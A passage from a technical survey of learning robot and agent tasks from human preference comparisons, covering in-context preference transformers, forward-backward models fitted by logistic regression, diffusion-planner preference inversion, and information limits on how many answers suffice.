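The policy affects only the second term, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$. Solving its formula for the score gives

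$$A(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + \beta \log Z.$$

A policy thus implies a score for every action, up to a constant. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the scores of the preferred action $a^+$ and the rejected action $a^-$. Both belong to the same state, so $\log Z$ cancels:

$$A(a^+) - A(a^-) = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+)}{\pi_0(a^+)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^-)}{\pi_0(a^-)} \right].$$

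Training can now adjust the policy itself until these differences match the labels.

Dong and colleagues print this term as $\log \pi_\theta(a) / \log \pi_0(a)$, a ratio of two logarithms, but the derivation requires the logarithm of a ratio. The error would reverse the training signal, making the rejected action more likely. Suppose there are five actions, $\pi_0$ gives each a probability of 0.2, and the policy gives the preferred action 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The correct difference is $\log 4 = 1.39$, but the published expression gives −0.86 because it divides by $\log 0.2$, which is negative. The ratio of logarithms is surely a misprint, since their final objective has the right sign. Their main text also reverses the KL divergence, though the derivation in their appendix has it the right way round. With the reversed version, the best policy would be proportional to $\pi_0(a)/(c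 - A(a))$ for some constant $c$, and the exponential formula would not hold.

With a uniform $\pi_0$, the reference terms cancel as well. Dong and colleagues then add a weight λ between 0 and 1 on the rejected action, so the final objective is

$$\max_\theta \sum \log \sigma\Big(\beta \big[\log \pi_\theta(a^+|s,D) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(a^-|s,D)\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Without the weight (λ = 1), only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. A policy that gives the actions 0.4 and 0.1 scores the same as one that gives them 0.04 and 0.01 and puts the other 95% on actions the oracle has not compared. With λ = 0.5, the expression in square brackets is 0.24 for the first policy and −0.92 for the second, so training favours the policy that actually takes the preferred action. The weight does not follow from the derivation, however. With λ below 1, the implied probabilities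 of the two possible answers no longer add up to 1, so the objective is a heuristic and not a proper preference model.

For a robot arm, the transformer predicts a mean action μ, and the policy is a Gaussian around it with a fixed spread. The log-probability of an action is then a constant minus a multiple of its squared distance from μ. With equal weights, training on one comparison maximises

$$\|a^- - \mu\|^2 - \|a^+ - \mu\|^2,$$

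which keeps growing as μ moves past $a^+$ in the direction away from $a^-$. Giving the preferred action a weight $w > 1$ creates a maximum at

$$\mu = a^+ + \frac{a^+ - a^-}{w-1}.$$

If the rejected action is 0 and the preferred action is 1, the best mean is 2 for $w = 2$ and 1.1 for $w = 11$. This may explain why larger values of λ improved performance in one of Dong and colleagues' ablations, where they put λ on the preferred action in the arm task. In DarkRoom, where they put λ on the rejected action, larger values reduced performance. Both results favour more weight on the preferred action, but Dong and colleagues leave open which term should carry λ.

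### Turning one trajectory comparison into rewards

A trajectory-level label doesn't identify which actions were good, so ICPO can't use it. In-Context Reward Generation (ICRG) first infers rewards and then passes them to an existing in-context learner. Its reward model is a transformer $\hat r(s,a|D)$ that takes the compared pair as context. The model trains with the same loss as Hejna and Sadigh's, but it adapts to a new task through a change in its input instead of its weights.

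The in-context learner is the Decision Importance Transformer (DIT), an earlier method from the same group, described in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026). Unlike DPT, which needs optimal actions, DIT can learn from mediocre trajectories as long as they have rewards. It trains one transformer to estimate the return that follows an action and another to estimate the return that follows a state. Subtracting the second estimate from the first gives $\hat A$, an estimate of how much better the action was than the behaviour policy's average. DIT then trains the policy to imitate every action in the data, weighting each by $e^{\hat A/\eta}$. If η = 1, an action with an estimated advantage of 1 counts about seven times as much as one with an advantage of −1.

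On a new task, ICRG receives a compared pair of trajectories and one more trajectory without labels. The reward model assigns a reward to every step of the unlabeled trajectory, and the policy takes that trajectory and its rewards as context.

As published, the training objective has a loophole. The context is the very pair whose label the reward model has to predict, and the model already knows which trajectory is the preferred one because it processes the two in separate modules. It could satisfy the objective by giving a high reward to any step that occurs in the preferred trajectory, without inferring the goal. On the further trajectory, such a model would reward resemblance to the preferred one. That could still be useful, but it would be closer to imitation than to working out what the person wants. With 5,000 pairs available for each training task, Dong and colleagues could have used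 one pair as context and predicted the label of another. (ICPO's published objective has the same loophole, unless the transformer's causal masking hides each step's own label.)

A general language model can also infer rewards in context. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a task description and the environment's basic code, and the model writes several reward functions. People watch videos of the resulting policies and give feedback, which is added to the model's context before it writes a better set. The model's weights stay fixed, but each reward function requires training a new policy, which is also the slow part of Hejna and Sadigh's method.

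### Unseen goals in two environments

Dong and colleagues tested their methods in DarkRoom, with 80 goals for meta-training and 20 for testing, and on Meta-World's reaching task, with 45 and 5. In the reaching task, a simulated arm has 150 steps to bring its hand to a point in space, and its reward at each step is minus the distance to that point. The methods differ in what they need:

| Method | Training signal | Context on a new task |
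|---|---|---|
| DPT | Optimal actions | Transitions with rewards |
| DP²T | Optimal actions | Preferences of either kind |
| ICPO | Step-wise preferences | One run with a label at every step |
| ICRG | Trajectory preferences | One compared pair and one unlabelled trajectory |

The agent could not explore the new task or ask questions. It had at most three recorded trajectories, of low, medium or high quality, from policies that earned about 20%, 40% or 80% of the best return. As a further baseline, Dong and colleagues trained soft actor-critic from scratch on each test task with the true reward for 1,000 episodes and used its best checkpoint for the comparison.

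With step-wise preferences, DP²T and ICPO nearly always did much better than the policies that had produced their context. In DarkRoom, DPT performed best overall, but both preference methods matched it when given high-quality context. ICPO did about as well as DP²T in DarkRoom without using any optimal actions. On the reaching task, ICPO consistently beat both DP²T and DPT.

Dong and colleagues suggest that optimal actions are a less informative training signal in continuous control. The result does not mean that preferences contain more information than rewards. Each reward in the reaching task is the exact distance from the hand to the target, and four such distances, measured from points not all in one plane, determine the target's position. DPT therefore had all the information it needed in its context and must have failed to learn how to use it, perhaps because it was trained on only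 45 goals.

With trajectory-level preferences, ICRG consistently beat DP²T on the reaching task, but both did less well than the methods with step-wise labels. Both did considerably better than soft actor-critic with its 1,000 episodes. Dong and colleagues report that ICRG clearly improved on the behaviour in its context when that behaviour was of low or medium quality, but they claim no such gain when it was of high quality. An agent that copied a high-quality context might have done as well. The paper plots all these results without giving exact scores, so it is hard to say how large the differences are.

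### How the context can reveal the goal

Three recorded trajectories are not many to ask for, but they can help a great deal. The theoretical framework of *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) separates the algorithm that collects the context from the expert that supplies the target actions. In ICPRL, expert knowledge also enters through the labels and the behaviour in the context.

Dong and colleagues call the step-wise preferences immediate, but the labels are based on the optimal advantage, which depends on everything that happens afterwards under the optimal policy. In DarkRoom, a step towards a distant goal and a step away from it both earn no immediate reward, so the oracle can tell them apart only because it has already solved the task. For the reaching task, the oracle uses the critic of a soft actor-critic agent trained to convergence on the true reward. People don't report such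 values. Someone who knows where the goal is could choose between left and right in DarkRoom, but small displacements of a robot hand are much harder to judge. ICPO does not use optimal actions, but its preference labels come from the same solution that would have supplied those actions.

The behaviour in the context can also reveal the goal or the labels. A policy that earns 80% of the best return in DarkRoom spends most of its time at the goal, so a transformer could find the goal by looking for the cell where the agent stays, without using the labels. In the step-wise setting, the agent always carries out the preferred action, so its path alone usually reveals the label. If the two proposals are left and right and the agent next appears one cell to the left, the oracle preferred left.

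Dong and colleagues did not test the transformer on the same contexts without the preference labels, so their results don't show how much of the adaptation comes from those labels. In the step-wise setting, a fair test would also have the agent carry out one of the two proposals at random, so that its path no longer reveals which one was preferred.

There may be an even simpler explanation on the reaching task. Dong and colleagues write that the agent observes the target position along with the state of its joints. If so, the agent can identify its task without any context. The description could be wrong, because Meta-World's benchmark for adapting to new goals normally hides the target, but whether the agent sees the target should be checked before anyone relies on ICPO's win over DPT.

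It is also unclear who would supply such a context in practice. When a person wants something new from her robot, she has no policy that already earns 40% of the best return on that task. The robot could record random movements, but in a large environment these may never come near the goal. ANOLE avoids this problem by reusing segments from meta-training. It also chooses its own queries, while the ICPRL agent uses whatever comparisons it is given. Dong and colleagues call this reliance on existing data a key limitation and suggest active querying during meta-training as future work.

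The step-wise experiments use millions of labels for meta-training, and Dong and colleagues propose that language models could provide them. In a small trial in DarkRoom, several open models from the Qwen2.5 family did poorly because they could not count how often a trajectory visited the goal. GPT-4.1 wrote a short program to do the counting and labelled all 100 pairs correctly. The prompt stated the goal and the scoring rule, so the trial tested counting rather than judgement.

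The test goals came from the same distribution as the training goals. In DarkRoom, meta-training used 80 of the 100 possible goal cells, so most unseen goals were next to goals the transformer had trained on.

### Can a transformer learn from a few answers where a recurrent network could not?

Dong and colleagues' bandit experiments give the clearest evidence that a transformer can use preferences. In a dueling bandit problem, which has no states or trajectories, an agent repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won. Each problem has 20 options, each with ten features that stay the same in every problem, and ten hidden weights determine how good the options are. ICPO trained on 100,000 such problems. In one test, its context consisted of comparisons between randomly chosen options. Random choices carry no information about the hidden weights, so any improvement with more comparisons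 had to come from the labels.

The measure was weak regret, the gap between the best option and the better of the two that the agent picks. ICPO's regret fell much faster than that of Double Thompson Sampling, a strong algorithm for this problem. The test was uneven, because Double Thompson Sampling does not use the features. It has to learn the preferences for 190 pairs from 200 comparisons, while meta-training has already taught ICPO, by design, how a result for one pair bears on the others.

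Some language models can, to a degree, use comparisons given as context without special training. *Beyond Numeric Rewards*, by Xia, Liu and colleagues, tested general-purpose models on dueling bandits and found that the best quickly reached low weak regret. Weak regret is a lenient measure because only one of the two options compared has to be good.

Results are more modest with few comparisons from real people. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trained a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture to predict a person's next choice from her earlier ones. The data came from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. For people like those in training, accuracy was 61% with four earlier choices in the context and 68% with sixteen. Adding the time each answer took raised accuracy with sixteen choices to 71%. A quick answer suggests a strong preference,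 which the choice alone does not reveal.

Sun and colleagues go further and argue that no transformer can adapt correctly to every new person from choices alone, even with unlimited data. Their proof covers only a network with a single layer of linear attention, which can only average the feature differences, each given a plus or minus sign according to the person's choice, and apply a fixed linear map to the result. Suppose the two options differ in one feature, always by 1 in either direction, and everyone in training gives it a weight of 1. The average is then $\tanh(0.5) = 0.46$, and the network learns to multiply it by 2.16 to recover the weight. A new person with a weight of 4 has an average of 0.96, which the network multiplies by 2.16 to get a weight of 2.1. It therefore predicts that she will choose the better option 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%.

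A deeper network could correct for this curve. If the comparisons vary in every feature, different weights produce different averages, so choices alone determine the weights in the limit. But GPT-2 did badly when the new person's weights came from outside the training distribution. On artificial data, its accuracy was 69% for these people and 93% for people like those in training. This is evidence about what the network learned from its training data, and does not show that the task is impossible.

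These results leave open why Ren and colleagues' recurrent encoder did so badly with comparisons in 2022. A transformer policy has one clear advantage over that encoder, which is that it does not have to represent its belief as a Gaussian with a single peak. But Dong and colleagues changed much more than the network. The recurrent encoder received ten answers, a fifth of them wrong, about random pairs of trajectories from a replay buffer. ICPO received 100 or 150 answers about single actions, computed from the solution to the task, and the behaviour in its context pointed towards the goal. ICRG received only one answer, but also three trajectories from policies already partly competent at the new task.

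The bandit results indicate that neural networks can probably interpret binary answers, but they don't show whether a transformer could match ANOLE. Testing that would require giving a transformer the same ten unreliable answers about the same pairs of trajectories, which none of these groups has reported doing.

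## Fitting preferences to a model trained without rewards

The fourth approach pre-trains a model using only recorded states and actions. Unlike Dong and colleagues' transformers, it doesn't need preference labels or optimal actions from many training tasks. The person's comparisons then set the vector that selects one of the model's learned behaviours.

### Comparisons as logistic regression

In the example of the robot arm and the window, the reward was a weighted sum of features, and the probability of an answer depended only on $w \cdot d$, where $d$ is the difference between the two segments' features. If the features are fixed and the person's task determines only the weights $w$, fitting her answers is logistic regression without a constant term. Each comparison is one training example. Its input $d_i$ is the preferred segment's features minus the rejected segment's, and fitting $w$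 means minimising

$$L(w) = \sum_i \log\big(1 + e^{-w \cdot d_i}\big).$$

The loss's matrix of second derivatives is $\sum_i P_i(1-P_i)\, d_i d_i^\top$, where $P_i$ is the probability the model gives to answer $i$. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the loss is convex. Gradient descent therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, although it can when training a neural reward model.

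A policy's successor features, $\Psi(\pi)$, are the expected discounted sum of features when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The policy's expected return is $w \cdot \Psi(\pi)$, so once $\Psi(\pi)$ is known, one dot product evaluates the policy on any task whose reward is a weighted sum of those features, with weights $w$. If pre-training has also produced the best policy for every $w$, the agent can use the policy for the fitted weights without further reinforcement learning.

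A household robot, for example, might have two features, how far it travels and how quiet it is, both measured relative to its average behaviour. Only the direction of $w$ affects which policy is best. The table gives this direction as an angle, where 0° means that only distance matters and 90° means that only quietness matters.

| Preferred segment | Rejected segment | Implication | Directions left |
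|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | $w_1 > 0$ | −90° to 90° |
| (0, 2) | (0, −2) | $w_2 > 0$ | 0° to 90° |
| (1, 3) | (3, 1) | $w_2 > w_1$ | 45° to 90° |

If the three answers are correct, the direction of $w$ lies within one eighth of the circle. Logistic regression makes the other directions less likely without excluding them. Because the answers are consistent, making $w$ longer always raises their probability, so the regression has no finite solution. With the length fixed at 1, the best fit is $w = (0.37, 0.93)$, a direction of about 68°.

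Suppose the robot can produce any combination of features within 4 units of its average. Its best behaviour for a given $w$ is then the point 4 units away in the direction of $w$. If it acts on the fitted direction, it earns at least 92% of the best possible return, whichever direction left in the table is the true one. Three answers are enough here because there is only one angle to find. Some of the comparisons also had to be between segments that differ in quietness, because any number of comparisons between equally quiet segments would leave $w_2$ unknown.

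### A policy for every vector

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced a way to learn the features and the policies together. It starts from the successor measure $M^\pi(s,a,s')$, the expected discounted number of visits to state $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows π. This measure depends on the dynamics and the policy but not on any reward. Multiplying it by a reward and summing over states gives the critic's value:

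$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,a,s')\, r(s').$$

A table of all these visits would be far too large, so the method approximates it with two networks. The forward network $F$ describes where an action leads, and the backward network $B$ describes the states that the agent may reach. If $\rho(s')$ is the share of the dataset in state $s'$, the approximation is

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\, \rho(s').$$

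Substituting this into the formula for $Q$ leaves

$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top z, \qquad z = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \rho}\big[B(s')\, r(s')\big].$$

The reward now enters only through the vector $z$. During pre-training, the algorithm draws many values of $z$ and, for each one, trains a policy $\pi_z$ to choose actions with a high $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. Given a reward after pre-training, the agent computes the corresponding $z$ and uses the already trained $\pi_z$.

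ANOLE and POEM meta-train on tasks that people designed and supplied with rewards. Forward-backward pre-training instead draws its tasks from the space of vectors. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this pseudo reward-free, because the algorithm still needs task vectors during training to optimise its policies. Nobody has to anticipate what people will want, but nothing concentrates the vectors on tasks people are likely to request. ANOLE's embedding of a running task has five numbers, whereas the forward-backward models below use 50 or 100.

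### Choosing the vector from comparisons

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rewards in this last step with comparisons. It treats the outputs of $B$ as features, so $r(s) = B(s) \cdot w$. The formula for $z$ then gives $z = Hw$, where $H$ is the average of $B(s)B(s)^\top$ over the dataset. Pre-training keeps $H$ close to the identity matrix, so $z$ and $w$ are nearly the same. The logistic regression on feature differences therefore fits $z$ directly.

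In practice, Yang and colleagues use cosine similarity between $z$ and each segment's average embedding instead of a dot product. They argue that the two are equivalent because the vectors have a fixed length. A single state's embedding can have a fixed length, but averaging different embeddings gives a shorter vector. For example, if one segment stays in a state the person likes, and another spends half its time there and half in states whose embeddings cancel out, the dot product gives the first twice the score of the second, but cosine similarity gives them equal scores. The difference may matter little for walking and running, where segments repeat the same movement.

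For most of their experiments, Yang and colleagues pre-trained one model per simulated robot on five million transitions. The data came from an exploration algorithm that seeks unfamiliar states, so they contain little skilled behaviour. A simulated oracle then compared 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments for each task. The agent could not act in the environment during training. One version of the method keeps the networks frozen and fits only $z$, while the other also fine-tunes $F$, $B$ and the policy for a million steps.

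Each score in the table is an average over four tasks in a domain, out of a maximum of 1,000. The strongest earlier methods, LiRE and OPRL, fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train a policy on the recorded data. The third column shows a frozen forward-backward model whose vector is computed from 10,000 transitions with true rewards.

| Domain | Best earlier preference method | Vector from true rewards | Vector from comparisons | Comparisons and fine-tuning |
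|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 (LiRE) | 386 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 (OPRL) | 720 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 (OPRL) | 562 | 663 | 847 |
| Point mass in a maze | 338 (OPRL) | 399 | 69 | 571 |

(The published average for the vector from comparisons on the cheetah is 344.7, but the four task scores average 424.)

Fitting only the vector beat the earlier methods in three domains, even though OPRL could select its own preference queries. In two of them it also beat the vector fitted to true rewards, although the compared segments covered up to 800,000 transitions and the true rewards only 10,000. It failed in the maze, where true rewards led to much better policies, so the frozen model contained useful behaviour that fitting to the comparisons did not recover. Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to data concentrated near the starting point. Even the fine-tuned version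 scored only 6 for the most distant goal.

Yang and colleagues introduced fine-tuning because the fitted $z$ often lay far from the embeddings of real segments. Fine-tuning improved the average in every domain, but it gives up much of the original idea. It takes about ten hours per task and updates the policy throughout, so it is reinforcement learning again, though on recorded data.

Their error bound shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, but it also depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $dd^\top$. This eigenvalue measures how much the segments differ along the direction where they differ least. For the household robot, it would be zero if all the segments were equally quiet.

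In a second set-up, all the comparisons came from 400 segments of 25 steps. Cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 reduced the fine-tuned version's performance on the quadruped by only about 10%. On the walker, with fewer than 500 comparisons, this version performed slightly worse than PSM, a pre-trained method that received true rewards for the new task.

Using the comparisons directly also helped. A variant that first trained a neural reward model on them and then fine-tuned with its rewards scored 85 to 194 points lower on the three robots with legs.

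Yang and colleagues also used existing human answers, 200 for a button-pressing arm and 100 for each of two datasets in which a simulated hand turns a pen. The fine-tuned method roughly matched LiRE on the button and beat an earlier method, DPPO, on one pen dataset but not the other. The pen results are weak evidence about learning from preferences, because 55% of the human answers for one dataset and 60% for the other contradicted the true reward. For these tasks, the researchers also added a term that makes the policy imitate the recorded actions, which may explain much of the method's success.

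### Preference inversion in a diffusion planner

*Latent Embedding Adaptation for Human Preference Alignment in Diffusion Planners* (Ng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the selecting vector to describe trajectories rather than to represent a reward.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise that the researchers have added to its training data. To generate something new, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in many small steps. Here the data are trajectories, so the result is a plan of states and actions. During pre-training, a small network $f$ compresses each full trajectory $\tau_{\text{full}}$ into an embedding of 16 numbers between 0 and 1, after masking the part that the planner has to reconstruct. The planner receives this embedding as context and learns to predict the noise ε:

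$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(\tau_k, f(\tau_{\text{full}}), k\big)\big\|^2,$$

where $\tau_k$ is a piece of the trajectory after $k$ steps of added noise. No rewards or preferences enter the loss. Similar trajectories end up with similar embeddings because the embedding has to help the planner fill in the missing piece.

Adaptation freezes the planner and runs this process backwards, which is why Ng and colleagues call it preference inversion. It searches for one embedding $z_w$ with which the planner best reconstructs the preferred segments (the winners), and another, $z_l$, for the rejected ones (the losers):

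$$\min_{z_w, z_l}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau_k^w, z_w, k)\|^2 + \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau_k^l, z_l, k)\|^2\Big].$$

When the planner generates a new trajectory, it follows the prediction for $z_w$ and moves slightly away from the prediction for $z_l$:

$$(1+u)\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau_k, z_w, k) - u\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau_k, z_l, k), \qquad u = 0.02.$$

A further guidance term strengthens the effect of both embeddings.

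Unlike logistic regression, this loss doesn't depend on which loser each winner was paired with. If the person prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, segment $B$ counts once as a winner and once as a loser, and the loss discards the information that $A$ is better than $B$. The method mostly imitates the winners as a group. Steering away from the losers improved scores by only 1 to 3%.

Ng and colleagues tested the planner on six datasets from simulated one-legged, two-legged and cheetah robots. They used 10 to 100 comparisons, with the higher-return segment always labelled as preferred. Preference inversion consistently beat guidance by a learned reward model and fine-tuning of either the whole planner or a small set of added weights. With few comparisons, these alternatives often did worse than the unadapted planner, but preference inversion improved on it even with ten. Fifty comparisons were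 enough on every dataset except one. The results appear only as plots, so the exact margin is unclear.

Some of these datasets may be unusually easy to search. Those that mix medium and expert behaviour produced well-separated clusters of embeddings with low, medium and high returns, and recognising the best of a few clusters takes much less information than finding an arbitrary point in a 16-dimensional space.

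The test with people was closer to personalisation. Ng and colleagues trained the planner on 750 successful episodes of a two-legged walker with different gaits, and three users each compared 100 pairs. One user wanted gentle hopping with moderately fast strides, and another wanted an upright body with a bent front knee. The users then saw trajectories from three methods and chose those from preference inversion in the vast majority of cases. This result is encouraging, but there were only three users, and the planner had already learned successful gaits before they compared any pairs.

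A diffusion planner can also learn its embeddings from labelled tasks. *Regularized Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Task Preference Alignment* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) trains an encoder on preferences from many tasks. These preferences rank any segment from the target task above segments from other tasks, and rank segments from the same task by return. The method also learns an embedding of the best behaviour for each task. Its embedding space reflects what people wanted in earlier tasks, whereas Ng and colleagues' reflects only which trajectories are similar.

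### When the features miss what the person wants

The main objection to fitting only a vector is that comparisons cannot recover an objective missing from the features. Suppose the person also wants the household robot to stay off the carpet. If two segments are equally long and equally quiet but one crosses the carpet, then $d = 0$, so the model gives her answer a probability of 50% for every $w$, and the answer has no effect on the fit.

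Logistic regression can also fit a preference she doesn't have. Carpet muffles the wheels, so segments on it tend to be quieter. If she keeps rejecting those segments, the fitted weights may favor noise.

In theory, forward-backward models can avoid this problem because they learn their own features. Touati and Ollivier show that with finitely many states and actions, a vector with more entries than there are state-action pairs is enough to represent every reward function exactly. Even a 10 × 10 grid with five actions would need more than 500 entries to meet this condition, but Yang and colleagues use at most 100 for robots with continuous movements.

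In reply, Yang and colleagues used linear regression to predict the true rewards of 10,000 transitions from the frozen features. The mean squared errors were between 0.0004 and 0.058, which they consider low enough to show that the features cover the test tasks. But the rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest mean squared error corresponds to a typical error of 0.24. The smallest error is for the distant maze goal, where the frozen model scored only 12. If almost none of the sampled transitions reach that goal, predicting zero reward everywhere would also give a tiny error.

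*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why average error can mislead. If the reward is an exact weighted sum of the learned features, regression finds the vector of an optimal policy. Otherwise, regression mainly fits the most common states and may be wrong about the rare ones with high rewards. An inaccurate reward can still lead to the right policy if the agent visits the same states. The paper's method, BLS, therefore starts from the regression's vector and adjusts it to widen the gap between high-reward and low-reward states. It improved performance on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks with dense rewards, but it needs true rewards and cannot add a missing feature.

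Fine-tuning $B$ on the comparisons could add such a feature if the network's input shows where the carpet is. The model would then have to learn both the feature and its weight from the answers, which is the problem that pre-training was supposed to remove. Ng and colleagues' planner cannot add a feature this way because all its weights are frozen. If its 16 numbers do not distinguish two gaits, no choice of embedding can select one over the other.

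## How many answers are enough

The methods described so far use between one and 2,500 answers on a new task. The number depends on how much is left to learn about the task after meta-training and on what the method uses in place of answers, but no method can go below a certain minimum.

### What ten answers can tell

Each answer is a choice between two trajectories, so $K$ answers can form at most $2^K$ different sequences. An agent that relies only on these answers can therefore distinguish at most $2^K$ tasks, or 1,024 with ten answers.

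Wrong answers lower this limit. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. The uncertainty about whether a given answer is wrong, measured in bits, is

$$H(e) = -e \log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

Each answer to a two-choice question can reveal at most $1 - H(e)$ bits about the task, where $e$ is the oracle's error rate and $H(e)$ is its binary entropy. $H(e)$ is 0 for an oracle that never errs and 1 for an oracle that tosses a coin. Before the answer arrives, the agent has at most one bit of uncertainty about it. Someone who already knew the task would still not know whether the oracle was about to err, so $H(e)$ bits of uncertainty would remain. Only the difference can be information about the task. This limit applies however the agent chooses its questions, although adapting each question to the earlier answers can help the agent get close to it.

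| Error rate | Bits per answer | Tasks that ten answers can separate | Answers needed for 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1,024 | 7 |
| 6.2% | 0.66 | 100 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 40 | 13 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 7 | 24 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 2 | 56 |

Ten answers carry about 2.8 bits at the 20% error rate of Ren and colleagues' main experiments, enough to distinguish roughly 7 tasks. They measured a 6.2% error rate with human answers, and at that rate ten answers carry about 6.6 bits, enough to distinguish roughly 100 tasks.

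These limits apply in the long run and are only a guide for ten questions. Over hundreds of answers, the share of errors settles near its average, so a good search can identify the task almost every time. Over ten answers, the number of errors varies widely. For any one task, one of the 1,024 possible answer sequences contains no errors, 10 contain one, 45 contain two, and so on. The agent can assign each sequence to only one task, so even if the sequences divided perfectly among seven equally likely tasks, it would find the right one at most 83% of the time at a 20% error rate. For 100 tasks and a 6.2% error rate, the maximum is 85%.

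### Why 18 candidates can be enough

The size of ANOLE's candidate pool comes from a different kind of limit, based on Berlekamp's volume. With at most two wrong answers, ten questions can guarantee finding the right candidate among at most 18 ($1024/56 \approx 18.3$).

This is more than the seven tasks in the table because the guarantee ignores runs with more than two errors. If all runs count and the error rate is 20%, no search can find the right one of 18 equally likely candidates more than 68% of the time.

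But the agent rarely needs the exact task. The pool only has to contain a task close enough for its policy to do well.

Scoring well is easy in some task families. Suppose a runner's target speed lies between 0 and 4 m/s, and the 18 candidates correspond to random speeds in that range. On average, the nearest candidate is 0.11 m/s from the target, while a single random guess is 1.33 m/s away. If the reward falls in proportion to the gap, choosing the nearest candidate avoids 92% of the reward lost by guessing. Choosing the next-nearest candidate instead lowers the reward only slightly, so a policy can score well even when the search misses the best candidate.

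A second dimension makes the search harder. On a square field, the nearest of 18 random candidates is on average 13% of the field's width away from a random goal, compared with 3% of the range for speeds. Doubling the precision takes one extra bit per dimension. The agent needs 3 bits, or about 11 answers at a 20% error rate, to place a speed in one of eight equal intervals, which puts it within 0.25 m/s of the interval's midpoint. The same precision in both coordinates of a 4 by 4 metre field takes 6 bits, or about 22 answers. Choosing between forwards and backwards is much easier. If the agent asks the same clear question ten times and follows the majority, it is right 98% of the time. Ten unreliable answers are about enough for a task family that varies in one number, provided that meta-training has already produced the policies.

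These limits do not explain why robot arms needed many more answers. Hejna and Sadigh's pre-training data cover 250 reward functions, and choosing one of them would take only 8 bits. Yet their method used 200 to 2,500 error-free answers on each new task. The new tasks were not among the 250, so the answers had to correct a reward model in all the states the policy reached during training.

### What each method uses in place of answers

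The table compares the approaches from earlier sections with the method in *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which learns each task separately, without meta-training. The table also mentions recorded data from the new task because somebody has to collect them, although they do not count as new environment steps.

| Method | Answers on the new task | New environment steps | Labels or rewards used before the new task | Agent picks the questions | Reported score |
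|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANOLE | 10 | None | True rewards throughout meta-training | Yes | Returns of 645 to 1,734 in three families with human answers |
| POEM | Up to 10 | Two runs per question, unless recorded in advance | True rewards throughout meta-training | Yes | Plots only |
| Hejna and Sadigh | 200 to 2,500 | 125,000 to 625,000 before the last answers | 1.5 million labels | Yes | Near 100% success on almost all tasks |
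| ICPO | 100 or 150, one per step | None, but one recorded run | 6.75 or 8 million labels | No | Plots only |
| ICRG | 1 | None, but three recorded runs | 225,000 or 400,000 labels | No | Plots only |
| Forward-backward model, fitting only the vector | 2,000 | None | None, but 5 million recorded transitions | No | 69 to 663 out of 1,000 |
| Diffusion planner | 10 to 100 | None | None, but recorded trajectories | No | Plots only |
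| OPRIDE | 10 | None, but a dataset from the new task | None | Yes | 65.3 on average, normalised |

The scores are on different scales, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. Even ANOLE's three returns cannot be compared with each other, because they come from different robots and reward functions.

The table shows which resources each group treats as plentiful. Ren and colleagues use simulator rewards freely in meta-training and save the person's time afterwards. Hejna and Sadigh use many simulator steps on each new task. Dong and colleagues avoid both new steps and training on the new task, but they rely on a large collection of labels and on recorded runs by policies that are already partly competent. ICRG needs only one answer, the fewest in the table, but that count is a poor measure of the total effort.

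The number of answers also doesn't show how long a person spends waiting. In Hejna and Sadigh's main trial with human feedback, one experienced user trained four policies in parallel, two with their method and two with PEBBLE. Each policy received 36 to 100 answers, depending on the task. Collecting the answers for all four policies took about 22 minutes for the easiest task, moving a point to a goal, and about an hour for closing a door, or roughly nine seconds per answer. That is two to three times as long as the judging alone took in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues. Hejna and Sadigh could not separate the time spent answering from the time spent waiting for the policies to train. With ANOLE, the person can answer all ten questions in one sitting because the policy doesn't train between them.

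### When an initial cost in labels pays off

Suppose that meta-training uses $P$ labels, and that each new task then takes $a$ answers instead of the $b$ needed by a method that learns tasks separately. After $N$ new tasks, the totals are $P + Na$ and $Nb$. With $s = b - a$ for the saving per task, meta-training has saved labels once

$$N > \frac{P}{s}.$$

For Hejna and Sadigh's method, $P$ is 1.5 million, and it needed a twentieth as many answers as PEBBLE. The break-even point depends strongly on how hard the new tasks are for PEBBLE.

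| New tasks similar to | PEBBLE's answers | Hejna and Sadigh's answers | New tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close | 4,000 | 200 | 395 |
| Door Unlock | 10,000 | 500 | 158 |
| Drawer Open | 20,000 | 1,000 | 79 |
| Sweep Into | 50,000 | 2,500 | 32 |

(For the drawer, Hejna and Sadigh also give PEBBLE's requirement as 25,000 answers, which would lower the break-even point from 79 tasks to 63.)

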